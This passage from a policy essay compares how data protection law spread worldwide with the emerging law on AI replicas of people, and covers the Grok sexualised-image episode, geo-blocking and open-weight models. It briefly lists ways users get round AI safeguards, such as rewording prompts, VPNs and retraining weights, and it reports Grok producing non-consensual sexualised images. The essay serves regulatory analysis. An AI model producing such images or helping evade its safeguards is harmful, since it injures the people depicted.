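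The movement is small so far, and Eggers herself thinks it unlikely that France or Germany will legislate soon. The Kluwer Copyright Blog also argues that courts can refuse to enforce a contract that would negate the person behind the image, even where a statute treats the image as an asset. If Cypriot judges took that view, they would apply an American-style statute in a way closer to French law.

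Americans have moved a little in the other direction. Rothman warned in 2019 that people could lose control of their own identities forever. The NO FAKES Act would limit sale and licensing, which makes the bill closer to German practice than to Tennessee's statute. If it passed, most large economies would share a rule that people can license a digital double but cannot sell it. National rules would then have converged more than they did in the first century of the camera.

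Differences over free speech would remain even if other rules converged, because Congress can adopt a European rule on contracts but cannot change the Constitution to balance speech against dignity as Europe does. The Supreme Court has decided only one case on the right of publicity, a 1977 dispute over a broadcast of a human cannonball's entire act. A cloned voice that says something new doesn't copy an existing act, so the case gives little guidance on how much of a replica law the justices would uphold.

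## What the spread of data protection law shows

Image rights laws stayed different for a century, but most countries adopted similar rules on personal data in about fifty years. Most countries with a data protection law took much of it from European texts. Replica law could converge in the same way. Whether it does depends on why data protection law spread. The possible causes are the appeal of the European text, access to European data, a treaty, and companies that applied European rules everywhere.

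### Fifty years, 172 countries

Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973, and by March 2025, 172 countries had one (Greenleaf, *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*, 2025). Ten countries passed their first such law in the 1970s, ten in the 1980s, 20 in the 1990s, 40 in the 2000s and 62 in the 2010s (Greenleaf and Cottier, *2020 ends a decade of 62 new data privacy laws*, 2020). Since 2020 the average has been 5.4 a year, well above the average of 3.3 since 1973 but slightly below the pace of the 2010s, probably because few countries without a law remain. In *Global data privacy laws 2025* (2025), Greenleaf concludes for the first time that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new ones.

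Greenleaf (2025) has since added the Gambia as the 173rd country, although the bill its parliament passed in September 2025 still needed the president's assent. Totals vary with the definition of a country. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, analysed 240 jurisdictions for its *Notes on the updated global privacy law and DPA directory* and found data protection frameworks in 179.

The laws also resemble one another closely. In a 2012 article, Greenleaf listed ten features that European rules required but the looser guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, did not. They included an independent regulator, access to the courts, limits on sending data abroad and extra protection for sensitive data. The 33 laws he examined from outside Europe had, on average, about seven of the ten. The GDPR, which replaced the EU's 1995 directive in 2018, has had a similar influence.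 Twelve countries passed their first law in the year or so before March 2022, and *Now 157 Countries* (Greenleaf 2022) finds that the GDPR substantially influenced most of these laws.

Some similarity would have arisen anyway. *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests* (Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues, 2021) cites the political scientist Colin Bennett, who showed in 1992 that computers had raised the same questions in many countries by the end of the 1960s, and that most of these countries settled on similar principles. Voice cloning now gives many countries a shared problem in the same way. But a shared problem does not explain why so many data protection laws contain seven of Greenleaf's ten features. The United States had as many computers as any other country but never created an independent federal data protection regulator, so computers alone did not lead countries to create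 one.

### What governments gained by copying

The EU's 1995 data protection directive allowed companies to export personal data freely only to countries with an "adequate level of protection", and the GDPR keeps this rule. The European Commission decides which countries qualify. It examines a country's privacy law, its regulator and courts, and how easily its police and intelligence agencies can obtain data. It reviews each decision at least every four years. In 2015 the Court of Justice of the EU held that "adequate" means essentially equivalent to protection in the EU.

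Once a country has an adequacy decision, a company in Paris can send customer records there as easily as to Madrid. Without one, the company usually has to add the Commission's standard clauses to its contract and check that the foreign country's law does not undermine them. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States without enough protection.

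A country that copies the European rules can therefore hope to spare its companies paperwork and risk. Canada was an early example. Mahieu and colleagues cite the sociologist James Rule, who wrote that getting an adequacy decision was a key concern in drafting Canada's federal privacy law. The law took effect in January 2001, and the Commission approved it that December.

The European Commission's January 2019 adequacy decision on Japan, the first under the GDPR, shows how the bargaining works. Japan's 2003 privacy statute had left supervision to individual ministries. A 2015 amendment created an independent regulator, which removed the most obvious obstacle, but the Commission still found gaps when talks began in 2017. Japanese law treated fewer kinds of information as sensitive than EU law. It also gave people no right to see data that a company would delete within six months.

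Japan closed these gaps without amending the statute again. Its regulator issued binding supplementary rules that cover only data arriving from the EU. Under these rules, a Japanese hotel chain must treat a French guest's trade union membership as sensitive and let the guest see their data, no matter how briefly it keeps the data. The chain generally needs the guest's consent before passing the data to a country without equivalent protection. The Japanese government also gave written assurances about police and intelligence access, and the regulator agreed to handle Europeans' complaints. Japan recognised the EU's data protection in return, and a trade agreement between the two took effect nine days later.

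For about three years, the hotel's Japanese guests had weaker rights than its French guests. In 2020 Japan's parliament dropped the six-month exception for everybody, effective April 2022. Japanese citizens then received a protection their government had first promised to foreigners, though the government may have had other reasons for the change.

The privacy scholar Paul Schwartz (2019) concludes from case studies that the EU negotiates with other countries more than it dictates to them. He finds that the adequacy requirement gave the EU significant leverage, but that the EU applied it flexibly and drew on privacy innovations from abroad.

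But adequacy explains only part of the spread. Fewer than twenty countries and territories have an adequacy decision. Excluding the 30 members of the European Economic Area, which need none, more than 120 of Greenleaf's countries passed a law without one. Some may still hope for one. Others had different reasons. Albania, for example, wants to join the EU and passed a law in December 2024 that it explicitly aligned with the GDPR. CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks countries chose European-style rules partly to keep data flowing and partly because they shared Europe's concerns. Siegmann and Anderljung conclude in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that foreign countries' attraction to the EU's blueprint caused most of its spread into their laws.

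Brazil fits this explanation. It enacted its general data protection law in August 2018, less than three months after the GDPR took effect, so its legislators could not have known how well the GDPR worked. But they could learn from more than twenty years' experience with the older directive, while drafters of replica laws have no comparable experience to draw on.

### A treaty that came second

In 1981 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, opened the first binding data protection treaty, Convention 108, for signature. Parties to the treaty must put a set of common principles into national law and generally may not block data flows to one another on privacy grounds. Countries outside Europe can join. *Global Data Privacy Laws 2017* (Greenleaf, 2017) called it the only viable global data privacy treaty.

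About 55 states belong to the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, but only eight come from outside the Council's region, all of them in Africa and Latin America. Each of the eight already had a data protection law when it joined. The treaty did more to spread such laws in Europe, where Britain passed its first data protection act in 1984 largely to ratify it. The United States, China, India and Japan have stayed out, and as of 2025 an updated version from 2018 still lacked the ratifications it needed. Outside a region with strong institutions of its own, a treaty on AI replicas would probably also attract mainly countries that already had a law on them.

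### What companies did for people outside Europe

The GDPR binds foreign companies that sell to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It applies regardless of those people's nationality, as *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains, so an American tourist in Rome has the same protection as an Italian. A Texan website with only Texan visitors has no duty under the GDPR. If such sites changed their behaviour when it took effect, European rules spread through companies without help from foreign legislatures.

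Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from May 2017, a year before the GDPR took effect, to November 2018, six months after. They counted the outside domains, such as those of advertising networks, that each site contacted when its page loaded, and separately counted the domains that set a cookie. They grouped the sites by where the company and its audience were, and estimated the immediate change in May 2018 after allowing for existing trends.

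| Company and audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains setting cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU company, EU audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU company, other audience | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Foreign company, EU audience | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Foreign company, other audience | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Even the sites in the last row, about 62 per cent of the sample, reduced their outside contacts, but only by roughly one domain for every three sites. By November they contacted more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their use of outside cookies also returned to its earlier level, then fell again in the autumn, perhaps because Safari and Firefox had begun to block them. Peukert and colleagues had no clear control group, so part of the drop could have another cause. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024)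 also checks for effects outside the EU and concludes that they were limited at most.

Some companies promised European users more privacy rights than they promised Americans. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter tracked the privacy policies of 693 American and European websites and hand-coded 150 of the American ones for nine items that the GDPR requires, such as a right to have data erased. In October 2018, 52 of the 150 policies met more than half of the items for European users, but only ten did so for Americans. Airbnb's April 2018 policy let any user ask for erasure, but its January 2019 version offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

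Google and Facebook, by contrast, announced new policies for users everywhere. Frankenreiter examined the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies and found that larger sites were more likely to treat all users alike. A higher share of European visitors made no clear difference. This is evidence against Bradford's view that companies apply one rule because running two costs too much, since large companies can best afford to run two. Frankenreiter suggests that the big services may have wanted to reassure customers or discourage new American regulation.

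Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, found more spillover, with 75 per cent of the firms in their sample using the same privacy policy on their American and European sites. The two results are compatible, because a single document can reserve some rights for Europeans, as Airbnb's did. But they do think cost matters, because firms were more likely to extend the cheaper protections. Interviewed for NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, they said the strongest predictor of spillover among their 177 firms was a physical office in the EU. European staff and in-house lawyers may persuade their American colleagues to take the rules seriously.

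Mahieu and colleagues tested how companies respond when people ask for copies of their personal data. Volunteers in Canada and the EU sent requests to 35 airlines and social media companies, and the researchers compared the responses with those in similar studies from 2013. The companies had become better at answering Canadians, although Canada's federal law had not changed. Europeans had the right to such a copy long before the GDPR. The main change under the GDPR was that regulators could impose large fines, so Mahieu and colleagues credit enforcement for the improvement.

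More recent measurements show many companies treating their European users differently from the rest. For *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) loaded the same popular websites from servers in ten countries in January 2025. Sites made an average of 4.8 tracker connections when loaded from Germany or Spain and 9.7 when loaded from the other eight countries. Of the 420 sites they could compare, 119 showed a cookie banner in every country and 97 showed none anywhere. Another 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain. Yu and colleagues see a moderate Brussels Effect in the 28 per cent of sites with banners everywhere, but conclude that EU law acts mainly as a "Brussels shield" for Europeans.

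The protection also depends on what people click. For *RegTrack* (2026), Prasad, Vora and colleagues visited 743 sites from eight locations. On sites with a banner, a visitor in France who clicked nothing encountered an average of 9.3 tracking domains, compared with 48.5 for a visitor in Ohio. When both accepted all cookies, the averages rose to 33.9 and 56.2. A consent rule for voice clones could similarly lose much of its effect if performers routinely accept a broad clause to get work.

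Some European companies seem to give users abroad less protection than the law requires. The GDPR covers an EU company's users wherever they are, but *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) compares about a thousand EU websites as seen from European and American addresses and reports very different results for the two groups of visitors.

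### Similar laws, different enforcement

Brazil and South Korea require opt-in consent for tracking, as the EU does, but Yu and colleagues found that websites there behave differently. On the most popular South Korean sites, 75.9 per cent connected to at least one tracker and only 1.8 per cent showed a cookie banner. The true gap may be smaller, because the crawler loaded only each site's first page and Korean sites may ask for consent when people register. Brazil's regulator has so far mostly punished data breaches, often by public bodies, and has done little about tracking. Singapore and South Africa have had privacy laws for more than a decade with no major enforcement against tracking.

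European regulators, by contrast, had imposed 833 fines totaling about €3 billion by March 2026 for processing data without a sufficient legal basis. Yu and colleagues note that their data show only a correlation between enforcement and lower tracking. Still, the Canadian study suggests the same explanation, since companies improved when penalties rose rather than when the right appeared.

Adequacy decisions do not remove the gap. The Commission recognised South Korea's protection as essentially equivalent to the EU's in December 2021, and it published a draft decision for Brazil in September 2025. Its review covers regulators and remedies as well as statutes, but does not measure how thousands of websites behave. Similarly, *Privacy Law in 2026*, published by the software industry association BSA, reports that governments around the world have put data protection frameworks in place but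 differ in how they use them (Krishnamoorthy, Naoe and colleagues, 2026).

Cyprus could have the same problem with replicas. It has Denmark's clause, but the clause will not help victims much if Cypriot police, courts and lawyers rarely use it.

### Where the European model stopped

The United States still has no general federal privacy law. Twenty-four states have passed comprehensive consumer privacy laws, 20 of them in effect by July 2026, according to *International U.S. data privacy laws and regulations you need to know* (2026). These generally let companies track people until they object, whereas the EU requires consent first. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) describes some state laws as modelled on parts of the GDPR, so European ideas reached the states without a federal law.

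The United States also obtained much of the reward without copying the law, because the EU made special arrangements that let American companies receive European data if they promised to follow certain principles. The Court of Justice struck down the first arrangement in 2015 and the second in 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data. The Commission approved a third in 2023, after President Biden had limited that access by executive order and created a new body to hear Europeans' complaints. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025. The EU did gain concessions on surveillance, but even with its market size it could not make Congress pass a general privacy statute. Denmark or Cyprus has far less to offer Congress in return for a law on AI replicas of people.

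Marotta-Wurgler and Davis add that voluntary compliance can work against legislation. When companies already give Americans some European protections, reformers have a model to show Congress but find it harder to argue that a law is urgent. YouTube's likeness detection could help or hinder the NO FAKES Act for the same reasons.

The EU's judges have limited how far its data protection law reaches. In 2014 they held that people can ask a search engine to remove certain results about them. Google removed such results only from its European sites, and in 2016 the French regulator CNIL fined it €100,000 for not removing them worldwide. In *Google v CNIL*, decided on 24 September 2019, the Court of Justice held that EU law does not require worldwide removal. Google must remove the results from its versions for all member states and effectively prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people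 in the EU from finding them through other versions. The court added that national authorities may still order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

Nine days later, the same court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland*. A Facebook user had insulted an Austrian Green politician, and Austrian courts found the post defamatory. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not stop a national court from ordering Facebook to remove the post worldwide, within the limits of international law. The order can also cover identical copies, as well as versions with essentially the same meaning if Facebook does not have to make its own legal assessment of them.

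Both rulings leave room for a national court to order worldwide removal, but the first concerns data protection law and the second concerns websites' liability for users' posts. The legal basis of a claim therefore affects how widely a replica is likely to be removed. A singer who uses data protection law to ask Google to remove search results for a cloned song should normally expect removal only within the EU. If she instead sues the platform that hosts the song for violating her personality right, she can ask a German court for a worldwide order. That court would still have to consider whether the song is lawful elsewhere, and an American court might refuse to enforce the order on free speech grounds.

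The EU has also begun to loosen the law that others copied. In November 2025, alongside its changes to the AI Act, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to narrow the definition of personal data and make it easier to train AI on such data without consent. The proposal would also let people set their cookie choices once in the browser. Yu and colleagues note that several American states already enforce this idea, so the EU is now copying others too.

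If the EU loosened the GDPR, the laws modelled on it would not automatically loosen too. Brazil would keep its 2018 text until its own congress changed it, and could end up stricter than the EU. Similar laws can therefore grow apart without any country deciding to leave the common model. Cyprus could soon be in this position if Denmark's final law differs from the draft that Cyprus copied.

### One model and a reward

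Countries that wanted a data protection law had one obvious text to copy. For a general right over one's face and voice, there are at least three models: Denmark's copyright amendment, the property right in the US NO FAKES Act, and the personality right in Chinese and Brazilian law. Denmark and the United States have not passed theirs. The law on AI replicas is roughly where data protection was in the late 1970s, when about ten countries had a law and there was no common European text. Rules on labelling AI content are closer to converging, since the EU's AI Act offers a single model and South Korea has already adopted almost the same exception for artistic works.

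Replica law also has no equivalent of the EU's adequacy decision. The EU has little to withhold from a country that tolerates voice clones, because the harm comes from fakes entering Europe rather than from anything leaving it. Reciprocal protection could reward countries for adopting replica laws, but the NO FAKES Act would not require reciprocity, and Denmark has little to offer foreign performers in exchange.

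For replica laws, the lack of a model to copy probably matters more than the lack of a reward for copying one. More than 120 countries copied European data protection rules without receiving an adequacy decision, but they all had a finished text that other countries had used for years. If the EU adopted a common likeness right, candidate countries such as Albania would have to follow, and others could copy it as they copied the GDPR. Without a common EU right, replica laws will probably multiply but stay as varied as they are now.

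Data protection law already covers part of the problem. Under the GDPR and most laws that resemble it, a recording of an identifiable voice is personal data, and a convincing clone of a living person's voice usually is too. If a company clones a Brazilian teacher's voice, the teacher can therefore complain to the data protection regulator without any new statute. A studio in Copenhagen that sends an actor's recordings to an AI company abroad has to follow the EU's rules on exporting personal data. But these laws usually exempt private use, and many don't protect the dead. Regulators that have yet to act against advertising trackers are also unlikely to pursue voice clones soon.

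Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively attribute much of the GDPR's influence on companies abroad to features peculiar to data protection, which is a reason not to expect the same influence from rules on AI replicas. Companies can switch cookie banners on or off by country, and they can do the same with the filter that checks whether a user may clone someone. If AI companies behave as websites did with cookie banners, a minority will apply the strictest consent rule everywhere and many will apply it only where they must.

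Greenleaf's checklist could show whether a dominant model is emerging. Researchers could list ten details of the Danish text that the technology does not require, such as the term of 50 years after death. If laws passed outside Europe by 2030 contain six or seven of these details, countries are copying one model. If the laws contain only one or two, that would suggest countries are responding separately to the same software. Any reward for adopting the model would appear as a reciprocity clause in a statute or trade agreement.

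Researchers could test the companies by sending the same cloning requests to the same services from several countries, as Yu and colleagues did with websites. The EU's ban on image generators without safeguards against sexual deepfakes took effect on 2 December 2026, which gives a natural date for the comparison. Anyone who recorded how such services responded to prompts from Texas and Germany in November can repeat the prompts now and see whether the responses changed in both places or only in Germany.

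## Whether AI services can follow different rules in different countries

Websites could show a cookie banner in Germany and leave it out in Texas. AI services could also follow different rules in different countries, though this seems harder because users everywhere usually get their answers from the same model. A company that had to stop people cloning voices in Denmark, but not in Sweden, could apply the rule in several parts of the service outside the model. If splitting the service there is cheap, companies have no technical reason to apply the strictest country's rule worldwide, and Bradford's condition of non-divisibility fails.

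### Where a company can put a rule

The six layers below run from how a model is made to how its output spreads. A VPN is a service that makes a user appear to be in another country.

| Layer | Can the rule differ by country? | Cost of the difference | How users get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Hardly; one country's data can stay out, but the finished model goes everywhere | Very high, since a second version needs a second training run | With difficulty, unless they can download and retrain the model |
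| Model weights | Yes | High for a new model, moderate for extra training of an existing one | Persistent or unusual prompts |
| System instructions | Yes, request by request | Almost nothing | Rewording, fairly often |
| Input and output filters | Yes, request by request | Low for the software, higher for testing, staff and appeals | Rewording, less often |
| Account and location checks | Yes; the other layers rely on them to tell countries apart | Low, or higher with identity documents | A VPN, if the service looks only at the connection |
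| Distribution on a platform | Yes, post by post | Low for large platforms | A VPN, or another site |

A national rule on training data changes a product worldwide. In November 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for the EU, asked the company to stop training AI models on information that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. Removing a whole kind of content from the training data has a stronger effect. When Stability AI removed most sexual images from the training data of its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, the model drew naked bodies badly for everyone, and many users kept the older version.

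In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, which are the numbers the model learned in training. DeepSeek's own app deleted answers about the Tiananmen killings of 1989. American firms that ran R1 on their own servers avoided that filter, but the model still often repeated the Chinese government's line because of its training. A month later the search company Perplexity published a version that it had retrained, with about 40,000 prompts, to answer such questions. This removed most of the Chinese restrictions built into the weights, for a tiny fraction of the price of a new model. Companies could adapt a model to the rules of one large market in the same way, but a filter is normally cheaper because they would have to test both versions and repeat the work with every update.

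System instructions are text that a company places before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. In minutes, a company can add a sentence for users in Cyprus and leave it out for users in Malta. In July 2025, after the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks, its maker, xAI, deleted an instruction that had encouraged politically incorrect claims. But system instructions are only one of several influences on a model's output, so a determined user can sometimes get around them.

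Filters are more reliable because they are separate software, and companies already vary them by region, as Google does for its video model Veo. With replicas, a filter can estimate whether a face belongs to a real person or a child, but it can't tell from a picture whether the person consented. The company must either ask for proof of consent, accept a ticked box, or refuse to depict any real person. Asking for proof is the expensive option, and the one a company would most want to limit to countries that require it.

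Location checks mostly stop casual users. In 2023, Italy's data protection regulator caused OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting round blocks rose. When age checks for pornography began in Britain in July 2025, the VPN company Proton reported that British sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400 per cent. Someone determined to make a fake of a former partner has at least as much motive to get round a block as someone who wants help with code.

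Platforms have been applying different rules in different countries the longest. In 2012 X, then called Twitter, introduced a way to hide a post in a single country. In May 2026 Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, published a promise by X to withhold accounts in the United Kingdom that are run by terrorist organisations banned there. Users in other countries can still see those accounts.

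Karttunen points out that Denmark's replica rule would also operate through geo-blocking. If someone posted a fake video of a teacher in Copenhagen, the platform would block it in Denmark, but colleagues who live across the bridge in Malmö, Sweden, could still watch it. The platform would not have to change what it does in other countries.

### Grok

The fullest test so far of whether an AI service can follow different rules in different countries, rather than one rule everywhere, began on 29 December 2025. That day, according to Warren, Elon Musk announced a one-click way to create and edit pictures with Grok on X. Users asked Grok to undress people in ordinary photographs, and Grok's account posted the results publicly.

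Most reports on the number of sexualised images Grok produced on X quote an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit organisation. CCDH sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images that Grok had produced there in eleven days and used an OpenAI model to sort them. According to Red Hot Cyber, the model scored 95 per cent on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, and people checked the images of children by hand. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample, or 65 per cent, were sexualised, which CCDH scaled up to about three million.

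With a random sample of that size, chance would shift the total by only about 30,000 either way. The definition matters much more. CCDH counted photorealistic people in swimwear or underwear and did not examine the prompts, so its figure doesn't show how many images altered a real person's photograph without consent. Warren's letter calls all of them sexually explicit, which overstates the finding. The estimate of 23,000 images of children is based on about a hundred in the sample, so chance could shift it by a fifth.

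Two separate counts suggest that sexualised images made up a similarly large share of Grok's output. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively classed at least 41 per cent of them, or 1.8 million, as sexualised images of women. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the European research group AI Forensics, examined more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent.

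Governments reacted within days, mostly under existing laws. French and Indian officials announced criminal inquiries, and Ofcom contacted X on 5 January. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia did so a day later, and the Philippines followed that week. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general began one on 14 January. The European Commission opened its case on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission began an inquiry under the GDPR in February. By then Irish police had received at least 200 reports of Grok images that might show child abuse.

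On 9 January, X limited the feature to paying users, as Newswav reported. On 14 January, it announced two further measures. The Grok account on X would stop editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes everywhere, but X would block the generation of new pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear only where such pictures are illegal. Musk wrote the same day that Grok would follow the standard of American R-rated films for nudity of imaginary adults, and that the standard would vary elsewhere with local law.

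The company therefore chose for itself to apply one rule worldwide to the act that had caused the outcry, which prosecutors on several continents were already investigating, and local rules to images on which laws differ. Regulators did not ask for more. Ofcom had told platforms that they could protect people in Britain without stopping users elsewhere from seeing the same content, according to nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. Ofcom called the January changes a "welcome development" but kept its case open, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

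The worldwide rule had gaps. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the standalone Grok app still undressed real people after X had restricted the feature. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain then tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and each other, often telling it that the person had not agreed. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, although its public account had mostly stopped producing them. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), citing Wired, reported that in June Grok's website still hosted dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American politician, and that guides to evading the limits circulated openly.

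British law explains part of the difference between X and the app. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography. On 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, Digital Policy Alert records. Ofcom could therefore regulate the image generator when it posted on X, but not when people used it separately. The British government said that month that it would close this gap in the law.

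The three Asian countries restored access by the start of February, after the company promised safeguards. A block takes a government little effort and gets a quick response, but it ends once the company promises changes, and the Reuters results suggest that promises were not enough.

None of the three large European cases has produced a ruling on the images. In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that on 14 October, after X fixed a fault in its age checks, the regulator set aside the parts of the case about children's access to pornography to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom has not issued a provisional notice, the formal step before a decision, and planned another update before the end of the year. It can fine X up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue.

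*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treated the Commission's case as undecided on 3 December. X has filed three yearly risk reports under the act, and none assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The Irish data protection inquiry has no known decision either. Unless one of these regulators fines it, X will have paid nothing in Europe for choosing local limits. But Clubic reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks linked to Grok above €460 million when it prepared to sell shares.

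### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is one of the strictest privacy laws in America. It requires written consent before a company collects a scan of a person's face, and lets people sue for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. In 2018 a Google app that matched users' selfies to museum portraits became popular across the United States, but Google did not offer the feature in Illinois. Google and Amazon have also sold face recognition for Nest cameras and Ring doorbells in other states while withholding it in Illinois.

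Other companies faced the same law and changed their services beyond Illinois. Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over the face recognition system that suggested names for people in photographs. In November 2021 it shut the system down worldwide and deleted more than a billion face scans, citing public concern and unclear rules in many places. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview AI, which sells a face search engine to police forces, agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies across the United States, and to stop selling it to police in Illinois for five years.

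Illinois has about 4 per cent of the American population, so a company loses little by leaving out one feature there, as Google did. Facebook, which shut down its face recognition feature everywhere, faced pressure from many directions at once, and the feature carried legal risk while bringing in little income. A company with a replica feature that makes money is more likely to withhold it in certain places than to drop it everywhere.

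The EU is too large for AI companies to leave out for long, so when they treat it differently, they usually launch there later. Google's chatbot Bard reached most of the world in May 2023 and the EU in July. OpenAI launched the first version of Sora in December 2024 without the EU or Britain, and added them about eleven weeks later. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones five months after American ones, and blamed competition law. Meta's assistant took a year and a half to reach Europe. It arrived in March 2025 with only text chat, and Meta had not trained it on Europeans' posts.

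In each case the company could delay its launch without any engineering work, because a product needs no filter until it launches. The delays ended once the company had satisfied a regulator or accepted the risk, and some of the products had changed by then, as Meta's had. This suggests that European users will usually get replica features late and with more checks, while American users keep the version they had.

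### The same question from different places

Researchers have tested whether models' answers differ between languages more often than whether they differ between countries. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied, Buyl and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They counted refusals and answers that left out important facts. Both occurred everywhere, but mostly in the language of the provider's home audience. Providers had therefore limited what readers in their own countries would see more than what foreign readers would see, either deliberately or through the models' training text.

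Other differences are unintended. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in seven languages. The chatbots repeated false news claims or failed to answer 55 per cent of the time in Russian and 34 per cent in French. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes, led by Singapore's, gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, on subjects such as crime and privacy. The institutes found that safeguards worked better in some languages than in others.

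A company may write one worldwide rule on replicas and still apply it differently across countries. Its filter may catch an English request to digitally undress a classmate but miss the same request in Telugu. To outsiders, this failure looks the same as a deliberate decision to be lenient in India.

Yu and colleagues compared websites from ten countries, but no one has published a similar comparison of how AI services handle likeness requests. Ofcom came closest when it announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok for February and March 2026, using accounts and devices controlled by its own researchers. Its October update gives no results from that audit, and an audit from Britain alone could not show how Grok treats a user in Texas.

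### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Only the first two layers in the table come with the published weights. The developer's instructions, filters, location checks and platform are not included, and whoever runs the copy decides whether to replace them. Users can also retrain the copy, which weakens any safeguards from its original training.

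The EU's ban on image generators without safeguards against sexual deepfakes took effect on 2 December. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. The sites drew 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide. Most seemed to rely on a checkbox or a warning about consent. When Mantzarlis and a colleague uploaded a photorealistic picture of a nonexistent person, no site rejected it for its content, and six produced a nude image for free. At least two sites sent the pictures to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

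One morning is too short a time to judge the ban. The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover its prohibitions, so the ban still applies to a site that uses a free model. But the act treats a model separately from a system built on it. Alibaba publishes the model, and the site that adds an upload button provides the system, often from outside the EU and under a name that is easy to change. The ban also applies to foreign developers who serve people in the EU, though, and national authorities can order products off the market, as Euronews (2026) reported in May.

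The Commission has therefore also turned to companies that lead users to the sites. On the ban's first day, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep undressing apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It used the Digital Services Act, since those companies do not make the apps. The companies can hide an app from European users only, so success would not necessarily help people in Brazil.

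Sites that host downloadable models have more power over the supply. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 public models made to imitate particular people, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022. An estimated 96 per cent of the models targeted women. Civitai, the best-known host of such models, banned models of real people worldwide in May 2025, mainly to satisfy payment companies. Two months later it blocked all British visitors because it judged the Online Safety Act too costly to obey. The payment companies' demand applied everywhere because Civitai funds its operations in all countries as one business, whereas it could comply with the British law by leaving Britain. Copies of many banned models soon appeared on other sites.

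Open weights weaken all three routes to convergence. They weaken the company route most, because no company runs a single service to which it could apply one rule. Developers can write territorial limits into a licence, as Meta did when it refused to license the image-reading models in Llama 3.2 to people or firms based in the EU. But the file is identical in every country, and people can download it without proof of address.

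When legislatures copy one another's laws, much depends on which act they forbid. The Danish and Cypriot rules cover publication, and they remain largely effective because a fake still has to appear somewhere public to do most of its harm. Laws against making an image, such as the British and South Korean ones, become hard to enforce when people make the images on private computers. Clauses on tools, as in the NO FAKES bill and Tennessee's statute, work against sellers and hosts but not against somebody who already has a copy. Trade pressure can make a government pass any of these laws, but it can't retrieve files that people have already downloaded. In practice, this pushes enforcement towards publication and payment, where large companies still act as intermediaries between makers and their audiences.

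### Tests that would tell

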